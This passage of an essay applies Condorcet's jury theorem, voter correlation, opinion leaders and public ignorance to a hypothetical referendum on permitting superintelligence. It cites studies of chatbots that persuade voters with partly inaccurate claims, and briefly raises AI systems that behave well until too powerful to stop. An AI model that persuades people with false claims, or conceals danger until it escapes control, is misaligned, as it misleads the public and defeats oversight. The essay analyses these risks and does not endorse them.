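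This limit can be lower than Dietrich and List's. In Dietrich and List's model, jurors are always more likely than not to interpret the evidence well, so a large jury fails only when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann's voters can have good evidence and still be wrong together because they share a bad theory. For example, accurate reports that an AI behaved dangerously in a test wouldn't help much if most readers had learned from films that dangerous machines look angry.

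The 0.8 is also an average over many problems, and a referendum on superintelligence is only one. With tens of millions of voters, the majority is almost certain to be right if voter competence on that problem is clearly above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is clearly below.

### How many independent voters is an electorate worth?

A common way to express dependence is to ask how many independent voters would produce equally steady results. Let r be the correlation between one voter's being right and another's, measured across the problems they might face. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If every pair of voters has the same r, the effective number of voters is

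n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As the electorate grows, the number of independent voters it is equivalent to approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between votes. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters, and adding another million members would hardly change that.

The formula for the effective number of voters comes from the variance of the vote share. If n independent voters are each right with probability p, the share who are right has variance p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between voters multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the effective number is how many independent voters would give the same variance. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies teams of AI systems, uses the effective number in a normal approximation to estimate how often a majority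 is right. With p = 0.6 and an effective number of ten, the estimated probability is about 0.74.

That estimate can be badly wrong, because the effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often it falls below one half. In the example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49, the correlation is about 0.32. If the lower competence were 0.51, the correlation would be about 0.31. The effective number is roughly three in both cases, and the normal approximation gives the majority in a large electorate about an 83 per cent chance of being right in the first case and 85 per cent in the second. As the electorate grows, the true probability approaches 50 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second.

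Aksu proves more generally that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that their shared circumstances push competence below one half (provided competence is never exactly one half). If shared causes make voters less reliable but still better than a coin toss, correlation only increases the number of voters needed to reach the same reliability. A high correlation between voters' judgements on AI in a survey would therefore mean that the majority's reliability depended heavily on the quality of whatever the voters had in common, not that the majority was unreliable.

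Correlation between neighbours matters less than correlation across a whole country. If a million voters live in households of ten, and each household always votes as a block, they are equivalent to 100,000 independent voters, which is still plenty. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) cites a general 2017 result by Marcus Pivato that large electorates can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the electorate grows. A documentary about AI that everybody watches is therefore a greater threat to the majority's accuracy than arguments within families.

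### Opinion leaders

Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989) introduced the standard model of an opinion leader, in which each voter adopts the leader's choice with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of that probability, so voters who follow the leader 20 per cent of the time have a correlation of only 0.04.

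Suppose each voter follows the same opinion leader one time in five and otherwise uses their own judgement, and that both the leader and a voter judging alone are right with probability 0.6. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. When the leader is wrong, this falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just under one half. In a very large electorate, the majority therefore almost always sides with the leader and is right about 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

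Voters' own judgement can outweigh a leader's mistake if the leader's influence is below a certain level. For two options, Karge's condition puts that level at (2p − 1)/(2p), where p is the chance that a voter's own judgement is right. The level is one in six at p = 0.6 and just under 2 per cent at p = 0.51. Voters who are barely better than a coin toss need large numbers the most, but even a little deference can stop their majority from correcting the leader's mistake.

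David Estlund argued in 1994 that, under certain conditions, deferring to opinion leaders can make individual voters more competent without violating independence, and so make the group more competent too. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that independence can survive when different influences happen to cancel out, but they consider such cases exceedingly rare. Even without independence, deference can make individual voters more competent. Suppose voters are right 45 per cent of the time when they judge for themselves, but half the time they instead adopt the view of a leader who is right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right 67.5 per cent of the time.

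A large electorate of these voters would almost always be wrong without the leader, and with the leader it is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the voters' own competence were 0.55, the electorate would almost always be right without the leader, and the same deference would lower its accuracy to 90 per cent. Whether deference helps therefore depends on how well the voters would have done without it, and nobody should assume that they would have done well on a technical question about AI.

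### Voters who copy one another

Voters also pick up opinions from people who know no more than they do. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, model a long campaign in which voters repeatedly copy someone chosen at random, either another voter or one of a few leaders who never change their minds. If three leaders support the correct option and two support the wrong one, each voter is right with probability 0.6 in the long run. If voters copied only the leaders, their votes would be independent and the majority in a large electorate would almost certainly be right. When voters also copy each other, the majority is right with a probability of only about 0.69, according to the paper's formula.

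The majority is therefore still right more often than a single voter, but copying removes most of the benefit of having many voters. In their 2026 paper, Braha and de Aguiar add voters who sometimes do the opposite of what they see. Any fixed rate of such contrary behaviour, however small, eventually drives the majority's accuracy down to one half as the electorate grows, because the number of leaders stays the same and noise outweighs the little information they provide. With many leaders, split in the same proportion, the 2025 model gives Condorcet's result again.

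How voters are connected also affects how accurate the majority is. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with an average of about eight connections each. Votes were more correlated and majorities less accurate in networks with a few very well-connected people than in random networks, and the reverse was true in networks where people mostly talked to their neighbours. The well-connected people act as secondary opinion leaders, even though they have no special knowledge. The model seems a fair description of how a slogan spreads, but nobody in it gives reasons or weighs evidence, so it may make real conversations look worse for accuracy than they are.

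Even rational copying can cause this problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that when people decide one after another, later ones can rationally ignore their own information and follow the earlier choices. If the first few are wrong, everyone after them can be wrong too. A secret ballot prevents this on the day of the vote, but published opinion polls can bring it back during the campaign.

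### A few laboratories and a few chatbots

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also hold much of the evidence about them. They run many of the tests, see the results first and decide how much to publish. If their tests all miss the same danger, journalists, experts and voters will miss it too, even if millions of people read the reports separately. A faulty test could also alarm them about a danger that doesn't exist.

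Chatbots add another shared source. Sasahara and colleagues describe people turning to AI advisers for questions they can't reliably assess on their own, and a ballot on superintelligence would pose such a question. In the opinion-leader model, suppose voters would each be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, but adopt a chatbot's answer 20 per cent of the time. If they all use the same chatbot and it is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority in a large electorate will also be right about 80 per cent of the time.

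Competition between chatbots could make the majority much less likely to err. If the voters divide equally among three chatbots whose errors are independent, the majority goes wrong only when all three are wrong, which happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the three chatbots always make the same mistakes, the probability goes back up to 0.2. Real chatbots are somewhere in between. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions, so they don't always make the same mistakes. But those models share some training data, and the figures don't measure how often they would be wrong together about a policy with no precedent.

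A careful voter might ask all three and trust the answer if they agree. A unanimous answer would be right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors were independent but 80 per cent of the time if their errors were identical, and the voter would see the same agreement in either case. Sasahara and colleagues point to experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

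Two sets of large experiments published in December 2025 show that chatbots can change political opinions. In *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues reported tests of 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 per cent. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

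In *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues reported experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with roughly 2,300, 1,500 and 2,100 participants. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. The chatbots persuaded mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it inaccurate, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims. The chatbots also had large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which is closer to a yes-or-no vote on AI than a candidate election is.

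These chatbots were instructed to persuade, and people who ask an ordinary chatbot about a referendum may get a balanced summary. Rival campaigns could also cancel out some of each other's influence. Still, the *Science* result poses a difficulty for the opinion-leader model, which treats a leader's influence and competence as separate. If developers gain influence by methods that reduce accuracy, the shared source becomes less reliable as its effect on voters grows.

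A chatbot could also make voters more competent. Someone who had never heard of AI safety testing could get an explanation in ten minutes, and if it was good, a difficult question might become easy for millions of people at once. But the companies that train the chatbots have a large financial interest in the result of this ballot. This matters even if they don't interfere with the answers, because a chatbot that accurately summarises the published evidence will still repeat whatever the laboratories got wrong. More chatbots summarising the same reports won't correct those mistakes. A separate organisation that tests the systems with its own methods might, because it would give voters evidence that didn't come from the laboratories.

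## What is competence on a question with no precedent?

Competence is easy to measure when the same kind of question recurs. A forecaster who says every evening whether it will rain the next day builds a record of thousands of answers, and p is the share that turned out right. A voter deciding whether the law should permit superintelligence has no such record, because no country has voted on the question and nobody has seen how either answer works out. Calling that voter 60 per cent competent makes sense only if the question belongs to a larger class of questions, of which the voter would get 60 per cent right.

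### Which class of questions?

A ballot question on superintelligence belongs to many classes at once. It is a referendum, a decision about a new technology, a prediction about a machine nobody has built, and a question on which experts disagree. A voter's competence differs between these classes, so someone could be right in most referendums but wrong on most questions that divide experts. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of jurors, who are presumably right in most trials but wrong in most trials where a seemingly honest witness is lying.

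Suppose one political question in five is confusing. Voters are right 79 per cent of the time on plain questions and 35 per cent of the time on confusing ones, or about 70 per cent overall. If half of the confusing questions and a tenth of the plain ones have no precedent, a question with no precedent has a 56 per cent chance of being confusing, compared with 20 per cent for questions in general. Each voter has about a 55 per cent chance of being right on such a question, which is above the one-half that Condorcet's theorem requires. The majority in a large electorate has only a 44 per cent chance, because it gets the plain questions right and the confusing ones wrong.

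An honest person using those figures would admit that they are invented to show the arithmetic, because nobody knows the real ones.

Unprecedented questions also have little in common with one another, so a person's record on some of them is weak evidence of how well they will judge the next. A statistician would normally use the narrowest class of questions that has a decent track record. For superintelligence, the narrowest class has one member and no record, and the wider classes leave out whatever is new about it.

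Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, notes that a contrived class of questions can make anyone look incompetent, for instance a class containing only the questions that person got wrong. He recommends a natural class, meaning one whose cases actually arise in the world, such as all the trials that come before a court. That works for courts because they hear many trials, but electorates don't vote repeatedly on superintelligence.

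### Why independence and competence don't hold together

Dietrich's main argument is that the choice of class affects Condorcet's two conditions in opposite directions. He starts with a tempting defence of the theorem, using judges in a criminal court. On this defence, the competence condition holds because most trials don't involve misleading evidence, so each judge is right more often than not. Independence holds too, because once the evidence and the discussion in a trial are fixed, an observer can't learn anything about one judge's vote from another's.

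Each half of this defence is reasonable, but Dietrich objects that "one cannot have it both ways" because the two halves use different probabilities. The argument for competence is about a trial drawn at random from a large class, while the argument for independence is about one fixed trial.

Suppose an observer holds fixed everything that could influence more than one voter on superintelligence, including the published tests, the news coverage and the popular theories about AI. The votes are then plausibly independent. If all this material favours a ban, the observer may predict that 90 per cent will vote for one. Competence is then 0.9 if a ban is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. To know which, the observer would have to know whether the material is misleading, and so whether a ban is right, and would then have no need to consult the voters. Dietrich suggests that finding out whether people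 are competent on one fixed problem may be even harder than solving it.

If the observer instead considers a large class of problems, competence above one half becomes plausible. But independence fails, because a run of wrong votes suggests that something has misled everybody.

Holding only some of the circumstances fixed doesn't solve the problem. Any common cause that isn't held fixed can still make voters err together, and each one that is makes it more likely that some of the problems have misleading circumstances. The New Jury Theorem avoids this conflict, but only by dropping the conclusion that huge majorities are almost always right.

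Another way to avoid the problem is to define the correct decision as the one that all the information spread among the voters would justify. Dietrich finds it more plausible that large majorities become infallible under this definition. Acquitting a guilty defendant is then correct when there isn't enough evidence to convict, and misleading evidence no longer counts against the voters' competence. But a majority could be correct in this sense about superintelligence and still permit a system that killed people, if the evidence gave no sign of the danger.

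### When the question comes up only once

Someone writing a constitution has good reason to judge majority rule by its results across a whole class of problems. If majorities get 80 per cent of them right, a country that takes a thousand decisions by majority vote can expect about 800 good ones, and it can correct some of the others. The country may not be able to rely on that average in a vote on superintelligence, because one serious mistake could prevent any later vote from correcting it.

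For a single ballot, the 80 per cent still describes how confident an observer should be, but it does not describe how voters behave on this problem. Dietrich considers a planner who must decide whether to trust a majority without knowing how able the voters are or how hard the problem is. Learning that some voters were wrong would make the planner expect more errors from the rest, so the planner need not be nearly certain that a large electorate is right. An observer of the AI ballot is in the same position and needs a range of possible values for p, the voters' competence, with a probability for each, rather than a single number.

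### Can voters do worse than a coin?

Voters can do worse than a coin toss, because they rely on reports that may be false, and someone who reasons carefully from a false report can be wrong nearly every time. This weakens one argument for putting most of that probability above one half, which is that a voter who knows nothing about AI could toss a coin and be right half the time, so any knowledge should be an improvement. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks a systematically biased person is no more mysterious than a coin that keeps landing heads less than half the time.

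Estlund's example is the United States Congress, where Democrats and Republicans often vote against each other. On issues where they always disagree, one party's competence is one minus the other's, so they can't both be above one half. If the parties are the same size, the average competence of their members can't be above one half either. Estlund thinks either party could easily be below one half, and if so, the average member of Congress could be as well.

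Dietrich argues that systematic incompetence should be unstable, because people who noticed that they were usually wrong could start voting for whatever seemed wrong to them, raising a competence of 0.4 to 0.6. This seems right for a forecaster who finds out every morning whether it rained. It offers little reassurance about votes on superintelligence, because voters have no earlier results that would show them they are usually wrong.

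A second argument is that people are mostly right in daily life, about things like which shops are open, which neighbours are honest and whether the bridge will hold. But they rarely vote on such questions. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that a question often goes to a vote because there is a good case on both sides. Suppose a population is right about 95 questions in every 100, but votes only on the ten most disputed, which include all five of its mistakes. Its majorities would then be right on only half the questions they voted on. People also find out quickly when they are wrong in daily life, but not when they vote on a machine that hasn't been built.

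The third, more modest argument is that if everybody is ignorant, p should be exactly one half, so a large electorate would at least do no harm. Owen, Grofman and Feld state that a majority of any size is then right half the time. This holds if ignorant voters guess independently. If they all fall back on the same default, such as keeping the law as it is, then p is 1 when the default is right and 0 when it is wrong. An observer who doesn't know whether the default is right may put the majority's chances at one half, but that estimate reflects the observer's ignorance rather than the voters' competence.

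Estlund raises a subtler objection to this argument, which he calls the disjunction problem. Suppose voters choose among options A, B and C, and A is correct. A voter with a 0.34 chance of choosing A does slightly better than random. If the ballot instead offers only A or "not A", a random pick would choose A half the time, so the same assumption that voters do slightly better than random now requires a competence above 0.5, even though the voters know no more than before. Since almost any policy can be split into finer options (a bridge could have two lanes or four), there is no neutral standard of random choice that voters are certain to meet.

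Estlund illustrates this with the story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked whether the animal is an elephant, each would sensibly answer no, because it could be any of dozens of animals. They would all be wrong, and each would have had a better chance of being right by tossing a coin. Estlund hopes they can do better by talking to each other, but neither Condorcet's theorem nor a simple count of opinions includes discussion.

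Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that Estlund overstates the problem. It arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, and even then voters can be competent on average. For example, if an animal is equally likely to be any of twenty kinds, a voter who always answers "not an elephant" is right 95 per cent of the time. This is a fair defence of voters who judge many animals, but they are still wrong whenever the animal is an elephant, and an observer who meets only one animal can't rule that out in advance.

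The AI ballot could easily have this structure. Suppose there are ten independent ways in which people might lose control of a superintelligent system, each with a 10 per cent chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A voter who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely, and may conclude that loss of control is unlikely too. A voter can just as easily make the opposite mistake by inventing ten dramatic stories, giving each a 10 per cent chance for no good reason, and voting for a ban out of fear.

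Estlund's objections show that we need evidence to claim that voters' competence is above one half. They don't show that voters are usually worse than a coin, and he doesn't claim that they do. For a question with no precedent, evidence of competence has to come from similar questions, which brings back the problem of choosing which class of questions to use.

### Condorcet's own doubts

In the *Essay* of 1785, Condorcet argued that a very large assembly can't be made up of very enlightened people, and that its members will probably combine great ignorance with many prejudices on many subjects. There will then be many questions on which each voter's chance of being right is below one half. On those questions, he concluded, the larger the assembly, the more likely it is to decide wrongly.

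Condorcet's worry also links two quantities that his formula treats as separate, since the number of voters can affect their average competence. Nine people with p = 0.7 have a correct majority with probability 0.90. If expanding the group to 1,001 lowers everybody's competence to 0.51, the probability falls to 0.74, and if it lowers it to 0.49, the probability falls to 0.26. (Replacing the nine with a cross-section of the public needn't have that effect, of course, if the nine were no better informed to begin with.)

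Condorcet thought it could be dangerous to give a democratic constitution to an unenlightened people. But he thought their assemblies would be harmless if they decided only matters of safety, liberty and property, where a direct personal interest is enough to enlighten everyone. Superintelligence concerns all three, but people can have a stake in it without understanding it. They know from experience what a theft or an arrest does to them, but no one has that kind of experience of superintelligence.

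### What a landslide shows

The result alone does not reveal whether the voters were competent. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.6 chance that p is 0.7 and a 0.4 chance that it is 0.3, and that a ban and permission are equally likely to be right. Ten million people vote, and the ban wins by 70% to 30%.

Two explanations fit this result. Either p is 0.7 and the ban is right, which had a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 beforehand, or p is 0.3 and permission is right, which had a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A 70 to 30 vote for the ban is equally likely under both, so the chance that the majority is right is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. The observer gave the voters a 0.6 chance of being competent before the vote, and the landslide among ten million people didn't change that probability.

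A single voter in this example is right with probability 0.54, the average of the two competences. If ten people vote and split 7 to 3, the majority is right with probability 0.59. If a hundred people split 70 to 30, the probability is 0.60, and the remaining 9,999,900 voters make no noticeable difference. Someone who put 0.54 into Condorcet's formula would conclude that the majority of ten million voters was almost certain to be right.

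Goodin and Estlund reach the general version of this result. In a large electorate of independent, equally competent voters, a 70 to 30 vote means that competence was about 0.7 or about 0.3. They suggest asking which is easier to believe. Someone with ordinary charity towards fellow citizens will find it hard to believe that each was only 30 per cent likely to be right, but after a very close vote will find 0.499 almost as believable as 0.501. A landslide therefore persuades that person more than a narrow win does.

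Goodin and Estlund also give a case where a landslide should arouse suspicion. In 1964, about 98 per cent of the American senators who voted supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which let President Johnson use force in Vietnam. It is implausible that senators were either 98 per cent or only 2 per cent reliable on such a question. Goodin and Estlund think the most likely explanation is that the senators all relied on the same false account from Johnson.

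Romeijn and Atkinson (2011), in *Learning juror competence*, calculate what a vote shows about the jurors' competence. They first assume that every competence between one half and one is equally likely, then update those probabilities using the vote. Their preprint, *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (2009), compares a jury of ten that votes 10 to 0 with a jury of a hundred that votes 56 to 44. With a fixed competence, Condorcet's formula favours the larger jury, because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. When competence is unknown, the unanimous ten are right with probability 0.9995 and the hundred with probability 0.88, because the close vote suggests that the question was hard.

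On Romeijn and Atkinson's assumptions, a given lead is weaker evidence that the majority is right when the electorate is larger. A 115-vote lead, which gave the majority a 0.99 chance of being right with p fixed at 0.51, gives it a chance of about 0.87 in a town of 10,000 voters and about 0.51 in a country of ten million. For that chance to approach one, the lead has to grow faster than the square root of the number of voters.

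For the Bloomington council's 7 to 0 vote, the calculation gives 0.996, higher than the 0.94 from assuming p = 0.6. But Romeijn and Atkinson warn that unanimity in a small group may come from groupthink. They suggest that someone who suspects this should start with more weight on competences near one half.

Their model has a more serious limit for a question with no precedent, because it rules out competence below one half before anyone votes. Suppose instead that there is a probability c that competence is above one half, and that the possible competences below one half mirror those above. If R is Romeijn and Atkinson's figure, the majority is right with probability

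cR + (1 − c)(1 − R).

With c = 0.6, a unanimous vote of ten gives 0.6, and so does any lopsided vote among millions. With c = 0.5, every possible result gives exactly 0.5. We can infer from the margin how far competence was from one half, but not whether it was above or below.

The winning margin can be evidence of whether the majority is right if the observer didn't consider competences of x and 1 − x equally likely before the vote. Suppose the electorate is very large and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Let f(x) be the probability (or probability density) that the observer gave to a competence of x. If the winning side gets a share v of the vote, the odds that the majority is right are f(v) to f(1 − v). A larger margin makes the majority more likely to be right only if this ratio rises with v.

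The table compares three observers who all think, before the vote, that there is about a 65 per cent chance that competence is above one half. The first uses the varied distribution from Dietrich and Spiekermann, with competences from 0 to 1. The second uses a bell curve centred on 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The third thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that competence is 0.8, a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.6, a 20 per cent chance that it is 0.4 and a 15 per cent chance that it is 0.2, because she thinks extreme results usually come from a shared falsehood.

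| Observer | Majority right after 60 to 40 | Majority right after 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied distribution | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve around 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Suspects a shared falsehood | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The three see the same landslide and draw very different conclusions, though their arithmetic is correct. Deciding between them would require knowing how often large majorities are badly wrong on questions like this one.

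### What would make a new question easy or difficult?

Even without a track record, some features of a question can help us estimate p. Voters have to reason from something they know, so p could fall below one half if the new thing differs from the familiar things they compare it with. People who expect superintelligence to need patches and updates will be roughly right if it resembles earlier software in the ways that matter, but they will all make the same mistake if it doesn't. Voters could also err in the other direction if they reason from how humans behave when they have power and the system doesn't share their motives.

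Evidence can also mislead voters by looking reassuring until late, as the healthy-looking banks misled Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists. Suppose a voter believes that a dangerous kind of AI would have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a serious accident. The probability of ten years without one would be 0.35 if the technology were dangerous and 1 if it were safe, so after ten such years a voter who began at even odds should be 74 per cent confident that it is safe. But if the danger appears only once systems pass a level of ability that none has yet reached, ten years without an accident were certain either way and should not change the voter's confidence. Voters with the wrong theory would grow more confident of safety every year, and p would fall as the evidence seemed to accumulate.

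Voters can learn from early warning signs in time if a technology causes small accidents before it can cause large ones, and the small ones resemble the large ones. It helps if many people see different accidents for themselves, because their judgements then rest on separate evidence. Warning signs can also mislead voters when early versions fail alarmingly in ways that engineers later fix.

Caution is harder to classify, because a cautious electorate may reach the correct answer without its vote being evidence for that answer. Suppose 70 per cent of people will vote to ban any powerful technology they don't understand, whether or not a ban is right. Average competence is then 0.7 if a ban is right and 0.3 if permission is right, and the ban wins by 70 to 30 in either case.

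Caution may still be a good policy if one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Estlund allows democracies to do no better than a coin flip on some kinds of question. He weights decisions by importance, so avoiding disasters such as famine can make up for many errors on smaller matters. By that standard, voters who banned nine harmless technologies and one deadly one might have done well. That would depend on what the nine were worth, and a safe superintelligence could be worth a great deal.

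Part of the disagreement about AI is over which of these features it has. People who fear superintelligence can say that systems will behave well until they are too powerful to stop, while others can say that failures will show up early and engineers will fix them. Either view, if true, would also affect how likely voters are to be right. An observer therefore can't judge the voters' competence without taking a position on some of the same questions as the voters.

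## How much do voters know, and do their errors cancel out?

The public might make a good decision about superintelligence even if most voters don't understand it. If their mistakes fall evenly on both sides, the mistakes cancel and the few people who understand the question decide the result. Whether this happens depends on how many such people there are and how everyone else votes.

### What American voters know

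The standard source is *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, a 1996 book by the political scientists Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter. They gathered more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked Americans over about fifty years, such as how a bill becomes law, where presidential candidates stand and how many people live in poverty. A majority of respondents answered correctly on only four questions in ten, and fewer than a quarter did on one question in four.

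*An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics* (Delli Carpini, 2005) concludes that the average American is poorly informed but not uninformed. Most people could define a veto and knew that the Constitution guarantees trial by jury, but most could not define "liberal" or "conservative", or say how much of the federal budget went on defence. During the 1992 campaign, 86 per cent of likely voters in one survey knew the name of President Bush's dog, while 15 per cent knew that both candidates favoured the death penalty.

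Knowledge also varies widely around the average. On a quiz of 50 questions, a national sample got about half right, but the best-informed 30 per cent got more than seven in ten and the worst-informed 30 per cent about one in four. In a 1989 survey, the median score of affluent people was 1.59 times that of relatively poor people. So if the informed few do decide elections, the people deciding them are not representative of the electorate.

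More schooling hasn't made voters much more knowledgeable about politics. In a 1989 telephone survey of 610 adults, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1991) repeated fourteen questions that the polling company Gallup had asked between 1945 and 1957. The share of correct answers rose by 4 to 15 points on eight questions, fell by 5 to 10 points on three, and barely changed on the rest. Among people with the same level of education, knowledge seems to have declined.

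A recent survey is more encouraging. Pew Research Center's *Highly engaged Americans know more about politics* reports that in September 2025, 73 per cent of adults knew that the Republicans controlled the Senate and the same share knew this of the House, while 80 per cent recognised their governor's name and 86 per cent knew what a tariff is. But there were only four questions, all multiple choice, on things that had been in the news for months. Even so, 32 per cent of adults were unsure about at least one.

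The Pew survey also sorted adults into four groups by how much they take part in public life. In the least active group, 59 per cent knew who controlled the Senate, 37 per cent weren't sure and only 4 per cent got it wrong. People who don't know often realise it, at least when a survey lets them answer "not sure". They are also less likely to vote, so the electorate is probably somewhat better informed than the public as a whole.

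Researchers have studied what Americans know about national politics far more than what they know about state politics. *What Americans Know About Statehouse Democracy* (2023) addresses this gap with a survey of more than 30 political knowledge questions. Americans vote directly on laws only in states and localities, so a ballot measure on superintelligence would be held where voters' political knowledge has been studied less.

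### Rational ignorance

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that self-interested voters have little reason to learn about politics, because learning takes time and one vote almost never changes the result. This explanation of why voters know so little is called rational ignorance.

Suppose the right result in a referendum is worth $10,000 to a voter, her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million, and a month of evening reading would raise her chance of voting correctly from 0.5 to 0.6. The reading is then worth 0.1 × 0.0000001 × $10,000, or a hundredth of a cent. When she buys a used car, her choice alone decides which car she gets, so an evening's research could easily save her hundreds of dollars.

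The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the right result is worth $10,000 to each of 100 million people and she values their gains as her own, the same month of reading is worth $10,000 to her. A conscientious voter therefore has good reason to study a question as large as superintelligence. But few people seem to reason this way. She would also have to believe that the reading would make her more likely to be right, which is hard to be sure of when the evidence may be misleading.

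Downs's account fits the evidence that people learn political facts when the facts are easy to pick up. In 1956 and 1960, when the two American parties differed little on federal aid to minorities, about 20 per cent of people saw the Democrats as the more liberal party on the issue and about 20 per cent saw the Republicans that way. Delli Carpini reports that after the parties had moved apart, between 50 and 60 per cent named the Democrats and about 10 per cent named the Republicans. But rational ignorance explains only why voters know little, not how they vote when they don't know.

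### The miracle of aggregation

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that one person's answers to pollsters may vary from month to month, but the changes are largely random and average out across the public. In fifty years of American polls, they found that public opinion as a whole was fairly stable and changed in understandable ways when circumstances changed. Political scientists use the term "miracle of aggregation" for the general idea that uninformed voters' errors cancel out, so informed voters decide the result.

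Suppose 2 per cent of voters know the correct answer and the other 98 per cent guess, splitting evenly between two options. The correct option wins with 2 + 49 = 51 per cent. In an electorate of a million, chance will usually move the guessers' total for the correct option by about 500 votes, and it would have to move it by 10,000 to change the result. The 20,000 voters who know the answer can therefore decide the result even though the other 980,000 are guessing.

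It takes very little to spoil this. If 48.9 per cent of the guessers choose correctly instead of 50 per cent, the correct option gets 2 + 47.9 = 49.9 per cent and loses. In general, if a share i of voters is informed, the majority is wrong once the guessers lean towards the wrong answer by more than

i / (2(1 − i)).

| Informed voters | Correct votes if the rest split evenly | Lean among the rest that makes the majority wrong |
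|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 55% | 5.6 points |
| 20% | 60% | 12.5 points |
| 40% | 70% | 33.3 points |

Adding voters doesn't correct a lean. If the guessers in the first row lean towards the wrong answer by a point and a half, an electorate of a million will get the wrong result almost every time. Abstention by guessers helps more. If half of them stay at home, the informed 2 per cent can outweigh a lean of two points, and if they all do, only the informed vote.

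The example also assumes that informed voters are always right, which is a lot to assume on a question with no precedent. If they are right only 55 per cent of the time, the 2 per cent who are informed raise the correct option's share from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent, and a lean of about a tenth of a point the other way among everyone else would cancel that gain. Millions of guessers are unlikely to be that evenly balanced on any question. On superintelligence, the miracle would need either many more informed voters or informed voters who are very likely to be right.

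### Evidence that errors lean

In 1996 the political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether uninformed voters' errors cancel in American presidential elections. Using surveys from the six elections between 1972 and 1992, he estimated how the votes of people with similar social and demographic backgrounds varied with how much they knew about politics. He then calculated how each person would probably have voted if fully informed. For example, if well-informed churchgoing farmers in their fifties split 70 to 30 for the Republican and poorly informed ones split 55 to 45, the method would give all of them a 70 per cent chance of voting Republican.

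The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter were fully informed. Much of this difference cancelled out in the total, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but not all of it. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. With tens of millions of people voting, both figures would have been close to zero if the errors had been random and independent.

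Critics of this method point out that informed and uninformed people may differ in ways the survey didn't record. Someone who follows politics closely may be more ambitious, more partisan or more worried about crime than a neighbour of the same age, sex and income, so giving the neighbour the same facts wouldn't necessarily produce the same vote. Bartels also relied on interviewers' impressions of how much each person knew, and an interviewer could mistake confidence for knowledge.

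Scott Althaus applied a similar simulation to opinions about policy, in a 1998 article and then in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). He measured knowledge by people's scores on factual questions instead of interviewers' impressions. Simulating a fully informed public typically changed the share supporting a policy by six or seven percentage points, and on some questions it reversed the majority position. The informed public was more conservative about the size of government but more liberal on issues such as abortion, so the changes did not simply reflect knowledgeable people belonging to one political camp. Althaus warned against treating the simulated opinions as what people really want, and the same objection about unrecorded differences applies to his method.

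Shifts of this size can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. If a fully informed electorate would vote 53 to 47 for the correct option, a six-point error would defeat it, but at 70 to 30 it would still win easily. On Bartels's and Althaus's figures, ignorance is therefore most dangerous when even well-informed people would be closely divided, as they could well be on superintelligence.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan found much larger gaps, using a 1996 survey that put the same questions to 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. In one set of questions, respondents rated possible reasons why the economy wasn't doing better, from 0 (not a reason) to 2 (a major reason). The public gave "foreign aid spending is too high" an average of about 1.5, and the economists gave it about 0.1. Foreign aid was around 1 per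 cent of the federal budget, which supports the economists' view.

Caplan argued that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, overestimates the value of preserving jobs, and is too gloomy about the economy. To test whether economists differ from the public only because they are rich, secure or ideological, he estimated what the public would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security and political views. The estimated beliefs were closer to economists' views than to the public's actual views.

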